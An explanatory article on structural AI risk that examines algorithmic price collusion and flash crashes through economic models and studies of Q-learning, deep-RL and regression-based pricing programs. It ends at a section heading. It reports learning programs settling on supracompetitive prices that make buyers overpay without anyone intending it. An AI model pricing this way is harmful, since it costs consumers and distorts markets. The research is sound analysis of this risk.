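# Algorithmic pricing collusion and flash crashes as cases of structural AI risk

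## How automation can change a market's outcome without anyone intending it

Algorithmic pricing is the use of software to set a seller's prices, usually from data on costs, demand and rivals' prices. Algorithmic trading is the use of software to decide what to buy or sell in financial markets, at what price and how fast. Pricing programs can keep prices above the competitive level without anyone instructing them to, which economists call algorithmic collusion. Trading programs that each follow an ordinary rule can together cause a flash crash, in which a price falls steeply within minutes and soon recovers most of the loss.

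In both cases, the programs may work exactly as their owners intended, and the owners may only want a decent profit. An investigation may therefore find neither a malfunction nor a culprit, even though shoppers have overpaid or investors have sold at absurd prices.

### Accident, misuse and structure

By 2019, most people writing about the dangers of AI sorted them into accidents and misuse. An accident happens when a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Misuse happens when a person uses a working system unethically, such as by faking a video to defraud someone. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both labels focus on the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the tool or the system that failed. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes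 people's environment and incentives.

They illustrate this with the European railway network of 1914. On one prominent account, interlocking timetables meant that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but the trains ran as designed and could contribute to the war without anyone misusing them.

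A rough test of whether a risk is structural is to imagine that one agent, such as the malicious user or the careless engineer, had behaved better. It makes sense to focus on that agent if the danger would have been much smaller, but if it would have been about the same, the problem lies in the situation. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

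Structural causes can also contribute to accidents. In Uber's fatal self-driving car crash of 2018, the car detected the victim early enough to stop, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that jerky braking would make the car look bad beside competitors' vehicles. The online essay *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* concludes that any risk can be examined in terms of structure, and that it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is "structural". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines structural risk more narrowly, as harms that no human or AI intends and whose causes build up slowly enough for people to counteract them. Gradually rising petrol prices easily fit that definition, but a crash that is over in minutes fits only if we count the market's organisation, which developed over the preceding years, as its cause.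 For markets, a looser definition works better, in which structural risk comes from how a technology changes incentives and interactions rather than from one actor's malice or one system's fault.

*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools made for AI agents, describes the structural risks of these agents as mostly theoretical so far. Markets have a longer record because much simpler programs have been setting prices and trading shares for years. For this reason, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, uses German petrol pricing and the 2010 flash crash as case studies.

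### Two sellers and a stable price

Suppose two sellers offer similar but not identical goods, which cost them nothing to make. If one charges p and its rival charges r, the first seller's sales are

q = 1 − p + 0.5r.

A seller that raises its price by 0.1 therefore loses 0.1 units of sales. Its rival gains 0.05 of those units, and the remaining buyers buy nothing.

The seller's profit is p(1 − p + 0.5r). For a given rival's price r, this profit is highest where its slope, 1 − 2p + 0.5r, equals zero, so the seller's best reply is p = 0.5 + 0.25r. When both sellers choose their best reply, they charge the same price, so p = 0.5 + 0.25p, which gives p = 2/3, or about 0.667. Each then sells 0.667 units and earns 0.444.

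This pair of prices is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing only its own strategy. From here on, the competitive price means the Nash equilibrium price when sellers meet only once, and any higher price is supracompetitive. The competitive price here is still well above cost because the goods differ, so a small price rise does not drive every customer away.

The sellers could earn more by setting prices together. If both charge the same price p, each sells 1 − 0.5p and earns p(1 − 0.5p), which peaks at p = 1 with a profit of 0.5 each. But a seller's best reply to a price of 1 is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, where it sells 0.75 units and earns 0.5625, while its rival's profit drops to 0.375.

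| | Seller's price | Rival's price | Seller's profit | Rival's profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.889 |
| Both charge the joint-profit price | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Seller undercuts, rival stays at 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5625 | 0.375 | 0.656 |

The last column shows how much buyers benefit from the market, using the standard measure of what the goods are worth to them minus what they pay. When both prices rise from 0.667 to 1, the two sellers together gain 0.111 and the buyers lose 0.389, three and a half times as much. The difference is value lost because some sales no longer happen.

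An outcome is Pareto-inferior when another feasible one would leave some party better off and none worse off. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) gives the example of a race to build advanced AI, in which each developer speeds up because the others do, although all of them would be better off if all slowed down. High prices fit the definition less clearly. If only the sellers count, the competitive outcome is Pareto-inferior, since both sellers would prefer to charge 1. If the buyers count too, neither outcome is Pareto-inferior to the other, because moving from either price to the other hurts someone. The high price would be Pareto-inferior only if buyers could pay the sellers to compete, and shoppers have no practical way to do that.

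### Why the high price can last

If the sellers competed only once, each would be tempted to charge 0.75, so a price of 1 would not hold. Real sellers compete repeatedly, so rivals can respond tomorrow to a price cut made today. In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices high without any agreement or communication because each expects rivals to respond to a price cut. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a study for the European Commission's competition department, points out that this need not be collusion in the legal sense. Economists use the word because the resulting prices may look like those of a cartel.

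Whether the threat works depends on patience. Let δ be the weight a seller puts on next period's profit, so that 1 earned next period is worth δ now, 1 earned the period after is worth δ², and so on. Suppose each seller charges 1 as long as the other does, and goes back to 0.667 for good after any cut. A seller who sticks to 1 can look forward to

0.5 + 0.5δ + 0.5δ² + … = 0.5/(1 − δ).

A seller who cuts gets one good period and then competition for ever:

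0.5625 + 0.444δ/(1 − δ).

Sticking to 1 pays at least as well if

δ ≥ (0.5625 − 0.5)/(0.5625 − 0.444) ≈ 0.53.

A threat to retaliate also has to be believable. Ivaldi and colleagues say that retaliation must cost the price-cutter enough to deter price cuts, and that the other sellers must find it in their own interest to carry it out. Going back to 0.667 meets the second requirement because each seller earns the most by charging 0.667 when the others do.

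High prices are harder to sustain with more sellers. For identical goods, Ivaldi and colleagues find that the required weight on future profits is 1/2 with two sellers, 2/3 with three and 1 − 1/n with n, because a seller with a smaller share of the high profits has more to gain by taking the whole market. Possible newcomers also raise the required weight. If there is an even chance in each future period that an outsider will turn up and sell at cost, two incumbents need a weight of about 0.67 instead of 0.5.

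Sellers can meet the condition without colluding. Two very patient sellers who charge 0.667 in every period are also in equilibrium, since neither gains by raising its price alone. Repeated competition allows many stable outcomes, and Ivaldi and colleagues concede that economic theory is little help in predicting which one a given industry will reach.

### What automation can change

Suppose a seller gives next year's profit a weight of 0.5 and its rival takes a year to respond to a price cut. Because the weight is below 0.53, cutting the price is profitable, and the price of 1 collapses. If the rival instead uses software that responds within a day, the relevant weight is the one on the next day's profit, which is the 365th root of 0.5, or about 0.998. A seller that cuts its price now gains one day of extra profit but loses profit on every day after that, so the price of 1 can hold even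 though the sellers are no greedier and demand is unchanged.

The example overstates the importance of software a little. A yearly weight of 0.5 corresponds to an interest rate of 100%. A firm that borrows at 5% has a yearly weight of about 0.95, and could sustain the high price in this two-seller market even if responses took a year. Even the impatient seller doesn't need a computer, since any rival who responds within about eleven months is quick enough. Speed makes the difference only where something else, such as a larger number of sellers or a real chance of entry, has already brought collusion close to failing. The condition is also easy to meet once responses are daily. By the formula for identical goods, a weight of 0.998 would be enough for some 500 sellers, although hardly anyone would expect that many to reach an unspoken understanding. Fast responses widen the range of stable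 prices but, taken alone, are poor evidence that sellers are charging one of the high ones.

A rival must also see a price cut before it can respond, so information matters as well as speed. In a model that Ivaldi and colleagues take from Green and Porter, sellers observe only their own sales, and demand sometimes vanishes by chance. A seller with no customers cannot tell whether demand has vanished or a rival has secretly cut its price. To deter secret discounts, the sellers have to start a price war every time sales disappear, even when nobody cheated. If demand vanishes in more than half of all periods, they cannot sustain high prices. Software that reads every rival's posted price each hour removes the uncertainty about whether a rival has cut its price. It can also help buyers compare prices, so better information does not always favour the sellers.

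Automation can make strategies practical that people could describe but not carry out. No shopkeeper could match a competitor's every price cut by hand, day and night, across fifty thousand products. A program can, and a rival who watches it for a week will come to believe that it will keep doing so. Hammond and colleagues call this a credible commitment, meaning that a party has bound itself to a course of action and others believe it will follow through. They stress that parties can use this ability either to secure cooperation or to make threats. When a seller matches price cuts at once, a cut wins hardly any customers from that seller, so a rival has little reason to make one.

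The remaining change is in how sellers learn. Human managers draw on habit, industry gossip and some idea of what competition law prohibits. A learning program may have only a record of how much each price earned. It can arrive at high prices because they were profitable, as simple learning programs have done in simulated markets, and Hammond and colleagues note that developers need not intend this. A learning rule that reliably finds the best policy when it operates alone can also cycle through policies without settling when it faces another learner. Hammond and colleagues therefore warn that searching for equilibria can miss much of what adaptive programs do.

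An AI-shifted equilibrium is a stable outcome that a group reaches because automated agents changed its options, information, speed or way of learning. This can happen in two ways. Faster responses, better information or new strategies may make a previously unstable outcome stable, as when the rival's reaction time fell from a year to a day. Or the possible stable outcomes may stay the same, but programs that learn differently from people settle on a different one. In both cases, the claim that automation caused the change needs strong evidence. High prices after a firm adopts software might reflect more expensive supplies or the closure of a competitor, and only a comparison with similar markets that lack the software can separate these explanations.

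### Order books and the traders in the middle

Flash crashes can occur in markets, such as those for shares, where no single seller sets the price. Gould, Porter and colleagues (2010) estimate in *Limit order books* that more than half of financial markets match buyers and sellers through an order book, the list of all offers to buy or sell that nobody has yet accepted or withdrawn. The bid is the highest price any buyer is offering, and the ask is the lowest price any seller will accept. In an example from Gould and colleagues, the bid is $1.50 and the ask is $1.53. A trader who wants to sell four lots immediately gets $1.50 for two of them, which uses up the buyers at that price, then $1.49 for the third and $1.48 for the fourth. The bid has now fallen to $1.48 without any news about the asset. How far such an order moves the price depends on liquidity, the ease of buying or selling immediately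 without moving the price much. If the buyers offering the highest prices had cancelled a moment earlier, the four lots would have sold to the next-highest bidders, however low their offers were.

Much of the liquidity comes from intermediaries, traders who buy from sellers, sell to buyers soon afterwards, and hold little stock overnight. High-frequency traders are automated intermediaries that trade very often and hold positions very briefly. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2018), in *Automation, Intermediation and the Flash Crash*, observe that in electronic markets, participants with no formal obligation to act as intermediaries increasingly do this work. They can protect themselves by leaving when trading turns dangerous, but this hurts anyone who has to sell at that moment. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets*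 (2020), automated trading has improved many measures of liquidity in normal conditions, but some studies show that certain types of it may aggravate periods of stress.

### Three questions for every case

When prices stay high for months, a researcher who can estimate demand can test whether the outcome was an equilibrium by checking whether either seller would have earned more by cutting its price. If so, that seller's software may simply have priced badly, and a better program would bring prices down. A crash is harder to judge. A price that halves and recovers within the hour is not an equilibrium, but the arrangement that made the fall possible, in which fast intermediaries are free to withdraw, may well be one.

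In the two-seller market, the buyers lose, though they had no part in choosing the software. In a crash, for every trader who sold too low, someone else bought cheaply, so the sum of all losses is a poor measure of the harm, and it matters more who was forced to sell.

Rohin Shah, in a comment on the online post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, noted that "structural" suggests no particular person or organisation was at fault, whereas people readily blame a company for an accident, as they blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, likewise allows for harms with no single blameworthy party. But the absence of a blameworthy party has to be shown for each case, and blame comes in degrees. A reader's comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* lists the degrees that lawyers distinguish: intending a harm, knowing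 that it will follow as a side effect, knowing that it might, failing to foresee what one should have foreseen, and having had no way to know. Hammond and colleagues add that legal liability often depends on whether someone took reasonable care, and that courts have so far given little guidance on what users and developers of AI agents ought to expect. Blame can also depend on when a firm acted. A firm that installed pricing software before anyone had shown that such programs could learn to keep prices high has a better excuse than one that installs the same software today.

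## Q-learning sellers in a simulated duopoly

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two copies of a simple learning program set prices in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate and were rewarded only for profit. They earned most of the extra profit that a monopolist would have made over competing sellers. Economists have since debated whether the programs learned to collude or merely failed to learn to compete, and whether any real firm could wait long enough for the same result.

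### How a Q-learning seller learns

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Q-learning is a simple form that keeps a table of estimated values, one for each action in each situation. Here an action is a price, the situation is the pair of prices the two sellers charged in the previous period, and the reward is the seller's profit. Each entry estimates the total profit from charging that price now and the best available prices from then on, with later profits discounted by δ.

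After every period the program revises one entry:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next situation).

The learning rate α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, the old value is 5, the period's profit is 0.30 and the best entry for the next situation is 5.2. The new value is

0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 5.2) = 4.25 + 0.786 = 5.036.

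The experience pointed to a value of 5.24, and the entry moved 15% of the way there.

The last term of the rule lets a rival's retaliation affect the table, even though the program has no representation of a rival or a threat. Suppose a seller earns 0.32 every period, which is worth 0.32/(1 − 0.95) = 6.4 in total. A price cut would bring in 0.37 this period but lead to a state worth only 5.9, because the rival usually charges less after a cut. The cut is worth 0.37 + 0.95 × 5.9 = 5.975, which is less than 6.4, so a program with an accurate table keeps its price unchanged.

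A program that learns well alone may never settle on a strategy against another learner, or may settle on a poor one, so Calvano and colleagues had to simulate the market and observe the result.

### The artificial market

Each buyer takes one of the two products or neither. With a rival's price of r, a seller that charges p sells

q = e^((2 − p)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p)/0.25) + e^((2 − r)/0.25) + 1).

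Economists call this logit demand and often use it to describe real industries. Each unit costs 1 to make. At the competitive price of about 1.473, each seller serves 47% of buyers and 6% buy nothing. The two sellers' joint profit is highest at a price of about 1.925, where 27% buy nothing.

The programs choose from 15 evenly spaced prices between about 1.43 and 1.97. Each remembers both sellers' prices from the previous period, so its table covers 15 × 15 = 225 situations and has 3,375 entries, one for each price in each situation. To fill in the table, a program has to try prices that look bad, so in period t it picks a price at random with probability e^(−βt). In the experiment that Calvano and colleagues treat as representative, β is 0.000004, so the chance of a random price is still 67% after 100,000 periods and falls to 2% after a million.

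A session ends when neither program has changed its preferred price in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 consecutive periods. Nearly all sessions met this condition. Each experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions, and Calvano and colleagues tried 100 values of α with 100 values of β to check that the results didn't depend on a favorable choice of values.

### How close the sellers came to monopoly

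The profit gain, written Δ, is the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that sellers capture. Competitive profit in this market is about 0.223 per seller and monopoly profit about 0.337. If the sellers earn 0.320 each, then

Δ = (0.320 − 0.223)/(0.337 − 0.223) = 0.097/0.114 ≈ 0.85.

The average profit gain was between 70% and 90% across the grid of settings, and 85% in the representative experiment. Calvano and colleagues then changed the market in various ways.

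| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two sellers, representative settings | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| Two sellers, demand fluctuates at random (mildly, strongly) | 80%, 70% |
| Two sellers, 100 possible prices | 70% |
| An extra seller enters and leaves at random | under 60% |
| Two short-sighted sellers (δ = 0.35) | 16% |

The decline from two sellers to four fits the theory of tacit collusion, but it is smaller than early laboratory experiments with people might suggest. Those experiments often found tacit collusion between two sellers, rarely among three and almost never among four, although some later experiments found more collusion.

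When both sellers charge 1.78, a common outcome in these sessions, their combined profit is about 0.20 higher than at the competitive price. Buyers lose about 0.27 in consumer surplus, using the standard measure for logit demand.

The high prices were an equilibrium in 50.5% of the sessions in the representative experiment, in that each program's strategy was a best reply to the other's, at least at the prices the two actually charged. Across all sessions, the programs made on average 0.2% less profit than they would have with a best reply. They had met unusual prices less often, and their strategies were rarely optimal after all of them.

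Two controls tested whether the programs priced high simply because they learned badly. Programs without memory cannot respond to a price cut, so they cannot collude, and their profit gain was only slightly above what the coarse list of prices alone would produce. A future price war cannot deter short-sighted programs. At δ = 0.35 their profit gain was 16%, compared with the 12% that would come from rounding the competitive price up to the nearest listed price. Contrary to theory, the gain rose slightly again as δ fell further, and Calvano and colleagues attributed this to a side effect of δ on the speed of learning. The controls matter because in an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak, in which sellers chose quantities, those without memory or foresight held back output even more than the others, which could hardly have been collusion.

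### The forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues also tested what happens to a seller that undercuts its rival. Once a session had settled, they made one program charge, for a single period, the price that would earn the most against its rival's current price. Then they let both programs continue with the strategies they had learned.

In sessions where both sellers had settled on 1.78 and one then cut its price, the other lowered its price by about 13% in the next period, to roughly 1.54, regardless of the size of the cut. The price-cutter also charged a low price in that period instead of returning immediately to 1.78. Both sellers then raised their prices back to 1.78, usually within five to seven periods. The cut reduced the price-cutter's discounted profits by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

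This is milder than the threat in the earlier two-seller example, where one cut ended high prices for good. Such a threat would not work for programs that still experiment, because one random low price would trap them both in competition. Calvano and colleagues found no permanent price wars in their sessions, but after a small forced cut, both sellers set even lower prices in the next period. A system that simply drifts back to its resting point after a disturbance would not be expected to do that, and they took this as a sign of punishment.

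Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, replied that the same pattern can come from strategies that are neither collusive nor an equilibrium. Their example allows only two prices, 1.925 and 1.473, and both sellers charge the low price only in the period after A has undercut B. If an experimenter forces A to cut, both sellers charge the low price in the next period and return to the high one in the period after, which looks like punishment and forgiveness for cheating. A gains 0.030 from the cut and then loses 0.115, so the cut doesn't pay. The strategies are not an equilibrium because A never reacts when B undercuts, so B could charge the low price forever and earn 0.368 a period instead of 0.338.

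In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) tested 1,024 pairs of trained Q-learning sellers for weaknesses of this kind. They first confirmed the original result. When they forced one seller to cut its price, the rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and in 1,006 pairs prices returned to where they had been. Then they forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, which a colluding rival should welcome. The rival still cut its price in 960 pairs. In 914 pairs, all 225 situations led back to the same prices or the same cycle, so prices would have recovered from any disturbance.

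Punishing a price rise is odd but does not rule out collusion, since a threat can cover any departure from the usual price. The key test is whether undercutting is profitable. In 92% of pairs, a one-period price cut did not increase the seller's profits. However, a seller that planned its whole sequence of prices against its rival's fixed strategy could have raised its profits by 17.5% on average. In all but one pair, at least one seller could have gained this way.

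That is hard to reconcile with an average shortfall of 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso do not dispute the earlier figures. They describe those figures as losses from single steps, whereas they searched for the best plan over many periods. They also trained their sellers slightly differently, restarting from random prices every 10,000 periods. On this evidence, the price wars would deter a one-off price cut, but probably not a rival that set out to exploit the program. High prices lasted because neither program ever tried the plan that would have earned it more.

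### Sellers who take turns

In all these simulations both sellers set their prices at the same time, which real sellers seldom do. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Klein (2021) had two Q-learners take turns, so that each one responds to the rival's current price, which stays fixed for another period. The programs don't need to store older prices, because those no longer affect their profit.

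When the list of possible prices was short, the sellers often settled on a high price that neither could gain by cutting, and here too a cut led to a price war. With a longer list, they increasingly fell into Edgeworth cycles, a pattern also seen at petrol stations. The sellers undercut each other by a little until the price is low, then one raises its price sharply and the decline starts again. The cycles were generally not an equilibrium, so at least one seller could have done better, but they kept the average price above the competitive level for sellers who move in turn. High prices can therefore arise without simultaneous moves, although the timing of moves affects the pattern they follow.

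### Too slow to matter?

The objection that has done most to reduce alarm is that the programs take a long time to settle. With settings at the middle of the grid, those of Calvano and colleagues needed 850,000 periods on average, which is about 590 days at one price a minute or 97 years at one price an hour.

Den Boer and colleagues use the market with two prices to explain why the learning is so slow. As long as one seller mostly charges random prices, its next price hardly depends on the other's, so the other has no reason to avoid cutting its price. High prices cannot be an equilibrium until the chance of a random price has fallen below about 52%. The most robust strategy for sustaining them, called win-stay, lose-shift, charges the high price after periods in which both sellers charged the same price and the low price otherwise. It requires the chance of a random price to be below about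 29%. Even then, both programs have to try the high price together, more than once and close in time, while their experiments are becoming rare. In 1,000 simulations, 41% ended with both sellers using win-stay, lose-shift, and 53% ended with pairs of strategies that were not an equilibrium.

The delay also matters to the firm because, with δ = 0.95, profits after the first 165 periods make up less than 0.1% of the total that the programs are supposed to maximise. During those 165 periods, the programs choose almost every price at random. They still earn more than competitive profits, 0.280 a period against 0.223, but only because most of the 15 listed prices are above the competitive price. If the list were centred on the competitive price, random pricing would earn 22% less than competitive pricing.

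A δ of 0.95 is far too low for short periods. If a period lasts a minute, a dollar received an hour from now is worth less than five cents today. Den Boer and colleagues estimate that a firm that reprices daily and faces 3.7% annual interest should use about 0.9999. But Q-learning works badly with values so close to 1, because the entries in its table become very large and the program stops experimenting before it has estimated them. In the two-price market, the share of sessions that reached a collusive equilibrium fell towards zero as δ approached 1.

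Calvano and colleagues had conceded that the time scale was an open issue, but they pointed out that profits start to rise long before the programs settle. They added that firms can train programs before using them, and that better programs learn faster.

The objection shows only that a far-sighted firm would not buy this program in order to collude. A firm might still buy pricing software to save staff time, and its customers would eventually overpay whether or not collusion had been a good investment.

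### The same software on both sides

In the original simulation, the sellers use the same program, start at the same time, choose from the same list of prices and share the same α and β. Den Boer and colleagues add that setting the table's starting values requires knowing the firm's profits at every pair of prices, which a real firm would have to find out first. They expect the results to survive moderate differences in α and β. Different starting times might be harder to accommodate, and their main concern is that a seller might choose a different program.

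They tested it with Exp3, a well-known rule that keeps a running score for each price, chooses high-scoring prices more often and does not use the rival's price. The figures below are for δ = 0.9999. They use the same scale as the profit gain but count discounted profits from the first period on, so they reflect the profit lost during learning.

| | Rival uses Q-learning | Rival uses Exp3 |
|---|---|---|
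| Seller uses Q-learning | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Seller uses Exp3 | 0.62 | 0.37 |

A seller earns more with Exp3, the more competitive program, whichever program its rival uses. But if both sellers switch to Exp3, each earns less than if both had stayed with Q-learning, so the choice of software is itself a prisoner's dilemma. At δ = 0.95 the two programs did about equally well, because neither had time to learn anything.

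The version of *Artificial Collusion* in *Management Science* argues that so much synchronisation suggests the firms would need an explicit cartel agreement, in which case someone would be to blame after all. This may go too far, since two firms can have the same program because they buy from the same supplier. Den Boer and colleagues reject the word "autonomous" because collusive equilibria are built into the program once its author has chosen the memory, the prices and the fading experiments. A well-meaning programmer could write exactly the same code as a malicious one, so an investigator could not infer the author's intention from the program.

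Later work partly supports the worry about mixed software. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) paired a trained Q-learner with an agent that used a large language model to choose prices. The Q-learner did not respond to the agent's attempts to establish high prices. None of the 10 runs reached sustained collusion, whether the Q-learner's table was frozen or learning was switched on. But each run lasted at most 1,000 periods, which gives a Q-learner almost no time to adapt.

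### Training before sale

A firm can train its pricing program in a simulated market before switching it on, so that the program doesn't make hundreds of thousands of mistakes on real customers. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), an experiment on how people use pricing software, trains its Q-learner this way and describes the approach as common practice. It also cites a survey in which 27% of companies that sell repricers (programs that reset a seller's prices automatically) said their product learns by itself.

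Collusion requires both sellers, so a program that has learned to collude with one rival may not do so with another. Calvano and colleagues re-matched each trained program with one from another session. Average profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then rose again quite quickly. The new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the original time, at a somewhat lower profit gain than the original pairs. The recovery still took tens of thousands of periods, but at one price a minute, 40,000 periods come to four weeks, and a firm could easily wait that long.

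This recovery requires the programs to keep learning after the firm starts using them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso turned learning off and paired programs that had not trained together. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, the average price fell from 0.669 to 0.134. Each program had mostly learned a convention with its training partner. Den Boer and colleagues also object that a simulation cannot teach a program what real customers will pay.

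It is also not obvious which trained pricing policy a firm should choose. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) models this choice as a game and groups policies by how they perform with different opponents. Policies in one group rank in the top third with their training partner but in the bottom third against an opponent that exploits them.

Pre-trained programs do better in a simpler market. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) uses a market in which sellers choose whole-number prices from 0 to 5, and each of 60 simulated customers buys one unit from the cheapest seller if the price is 4 or less. The paper compares markets where trained Q-learners faced human volunteers with markets made up only of humans or only of programs. Two programs kept prices higher than two humans did, while one program and one human produced about the same prices as two humans. With three sellers,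 a single program made the market more competitive than an all-human one, but several programs could make it less competitive. The most successful programs had learned a win-stay, lose-shift strategy.

Werner adds a comparison that the original simulation lacked. High prices set by programs are no evidence of extra harm if people would have charged the same. However, strangers have far fewer conventions to disagree about with only six prices than with fifteen. Werner also reports that researchers at Alibaba, the Chinese retailer, have described a pricing system that uses a form of Q-learning, so the method isn't confined to simulations. Other large retailers combine machine learning with different techniques.

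### Faster learners

Q-learning is slow partly because it treats prices as unrelated labels, so the result of charging 1.70 doesn't change its estimate for 1.74. Deep reinforcement learning replaces Q-learning's table of estimates with a neural network, which adjusts its estimates for nearby prices at the same time. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tests one such method, soft actor-critic, in the same artificial market. One network estimates the value of prices, a second chooses them, and the program experiments most where its estimates are least certain. It aims to maximize average profit per period, so it needs no discount factor δ and avoids the trouble Q-learning has with patient firms.

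The programs ran for 50,000 periods, compared with the million or so that Frick attributes to Q-learning. At one price a minute, 50,000 periods take 35 days. Frick prefers to count in hours, because a firm has to wait for customers to react before it can learn from a price, and 50,000 hours is nearly six years. German petrol sellers took a couple of years to reach higher margins after adopting pricing software, so the simulation is closer to the pace of a real market but doesn't match it.

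The results were much less uniform than with Q-learning. Over 100 sessions, the profit gain averaged about 30% and ranged from 10% to 60%. Charging random prices from the same price range would have given 40%. Frick also repeated the forced price cut and found that it was unprofitable in 36% of the tests. In those cases, the rival responded with a low price for one period, and the two sellers then raised their prices step by step, each matching the other.

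The 36% figure needs careful interpretation, because the price cut was also unprofitable in 41% of the tests after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level. A seller near the competitive price has little to gain from any change, so passing the test there is weak evidence of collusion. The share then fell to 29% before rising to 36% as some pairs learned to hold high prices. However, sellers who failed the test usually failed narrowly. The typical gain from a profitable cut was a few hundredths of a percent or less, too small for a real firm to notice.

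With three sellers, the average profit gain was about 25%, and the learning took about as long. With four sellers, price wars strong enough to deter many price cuts took about 100,000 periods to emerge. Frick only partly answers the objection about Exp3, by studying what happens once both firms have committed to learning programs. These programs also fail often, and Frick accepts that firms are less likely to use software they know is unreliable.

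Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria warn in their survey of this research, *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly* (2025), that neural networks can produce high prices through unstable learning or quirks of their design, without any strategy. For example, in one of Frick's side experiments, another popular method, proximal policy optimisation, reached profit gains above 80% in around 5,000 periods, or about seven months of hourly prices. It did this by charging a high price whatever the rival did.

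## Pricing algorithms that raise prices without threats

A seller's software can keep prices high without punishing a rival, and even without any data on the rival. Researchers have found multiple ways this can happen. In several, the programs draw wrong inferences from their own sales data, and better learning would lower prices, but in at least one, neither seller could gain by changing its program.

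### Misjudged demand

Suppose each seller in the earlier two-seller market, where q = 1 − p + 0.5r, ignores the other and fits a straight line to its own past prices and sales. According to *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026), many firms price roughly this way, partly because they cannot always observe rivals' prices in real time.

Suppose both sellers charged 0.7 last month and 0.8 this month. Each sold 0.65 units at the lower price and 0.60 at the higher one, so each concludes that it loses half a unit of sales for every unit it adds to its price. The true figure is one unit, because a seller would have sold only 0.55 at the higher price if its rival had stayed at 0.7. Each seller kept some customers only because its rival also raised its price, but it assumes they would have stayed anyway.

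The line through the two points is q = 1 − 0.5p, and profit along it, p(1 − 0.5p), peaks at a price of 1, which is also the price that maximizes joint profit. When both sellers move there, each sells 0.5 units, exactly as its line predicted, so neither has reason to doubt its line. Either seller could still earn more by cutting its price to 0.75, so these prices are not a Nash equilibrium. The sellers keep them because each one's line predicts that the cut would reduce its profit from 0.5 to 0.469.

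Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and its size depends on how closely the two prices have moved together. Let s be the average rise in the rival's price that has accompanied a rise of 1 in the seller's own. The seller then estimates that it loses 1 − 0.5s units of sales per unit of price, and if both sellers make the same error, they settle at

p = 2/(3 − s).

When the two prices have been unrelated (s = 0), the sellers charge the competitive price of 0.667. They charge 0.8 when s is 0.5 and 1 when the prices have moved in lockstep (s = 1). The error can also help buyers, because prices that have moved in opposite directions make demand look more sensitive to price than it is. At s = −1, the sellers charge only 0.5.

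### How independent sellers fall into step

In 2015, Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt found that prices set by sellers of this kind could settle below, at or above the competitive level, depending on the data the sellers started with. Baek and colleagues object that this shows only that such outcomes are possible. For each final price, Cooper and colleagues construct a short price history after which the sellers keep charging that price, but they don't explain why independent sellers would have such a history. The histories that lead to high prices already contain prices that moved together.

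In the model of Baek and colleagues, the sellers' own pricing decisions make their prices move together. Each seller first tries random prices independently, then repeatedly fits a line to its prices and sales and charges the price that looks most profitable. Suppose both experiment in a narrow band around 0.5. Because the experiments are unrelated, each seller estimates its price sensitivity correctly and chooses the best reply to 0.5, which is 0.625. But both raise their prices at the same time, so each one's sales fall only from 0.75 to 0.6875, or half a unit per unit of price. These joint movements gradually outweigh the small random ones in the data, making demand look less sensitive than it is, and both sellers raise their prices further.

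If the experiments are very small and the process runs for long enough, two sellers who start at the same average price below 0.667 end up at 1. If they start between 0.667 and 1, they stay roughly where they began. Their prices start to fall together, but the shared decline makes demand look so insensitive to price that they stop cutting. Larger experiments pull prices back towards the competitive level, because more of the variation in each seller's price is independent of the other's. Chance also affects where prices end up. In 2,500 simulated runs with experiments centred on 0.66, just below the competitive price, about a quarter ended near that price and the rest near 1.

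Prices can rise even if the sellers start at different prices. Baek and colleagues prove that prices end above the competitive level if both sellers start above their best reply to the other's average price, or both start below it. If the two averages are drawn at random from a band around the competitive price, this happens at least 37.5% of the time in the two-seller market. In simulations, prices also rose from some starting points that the proof does not cover.

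They then simulated Boston's rental market, treating each of 801 representative homes as a separate firm. The simulation assumes that observed rents are competitive, so it is not evidence that Boston's landlords overcharge. Rents that maximised joint profit would be about 25% higher. After 50 periods of experiments and 450 of repeated estimation, more than nine in ten homes had rents above the competitive level, unless the experiments had centred close to that level. Most of the increase came within the first 50 periods of estimation, far sooner than the Q-learning sellers reached high prices. The mechanism therefore still works with many sellers and varied products.

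### Correlated experiments

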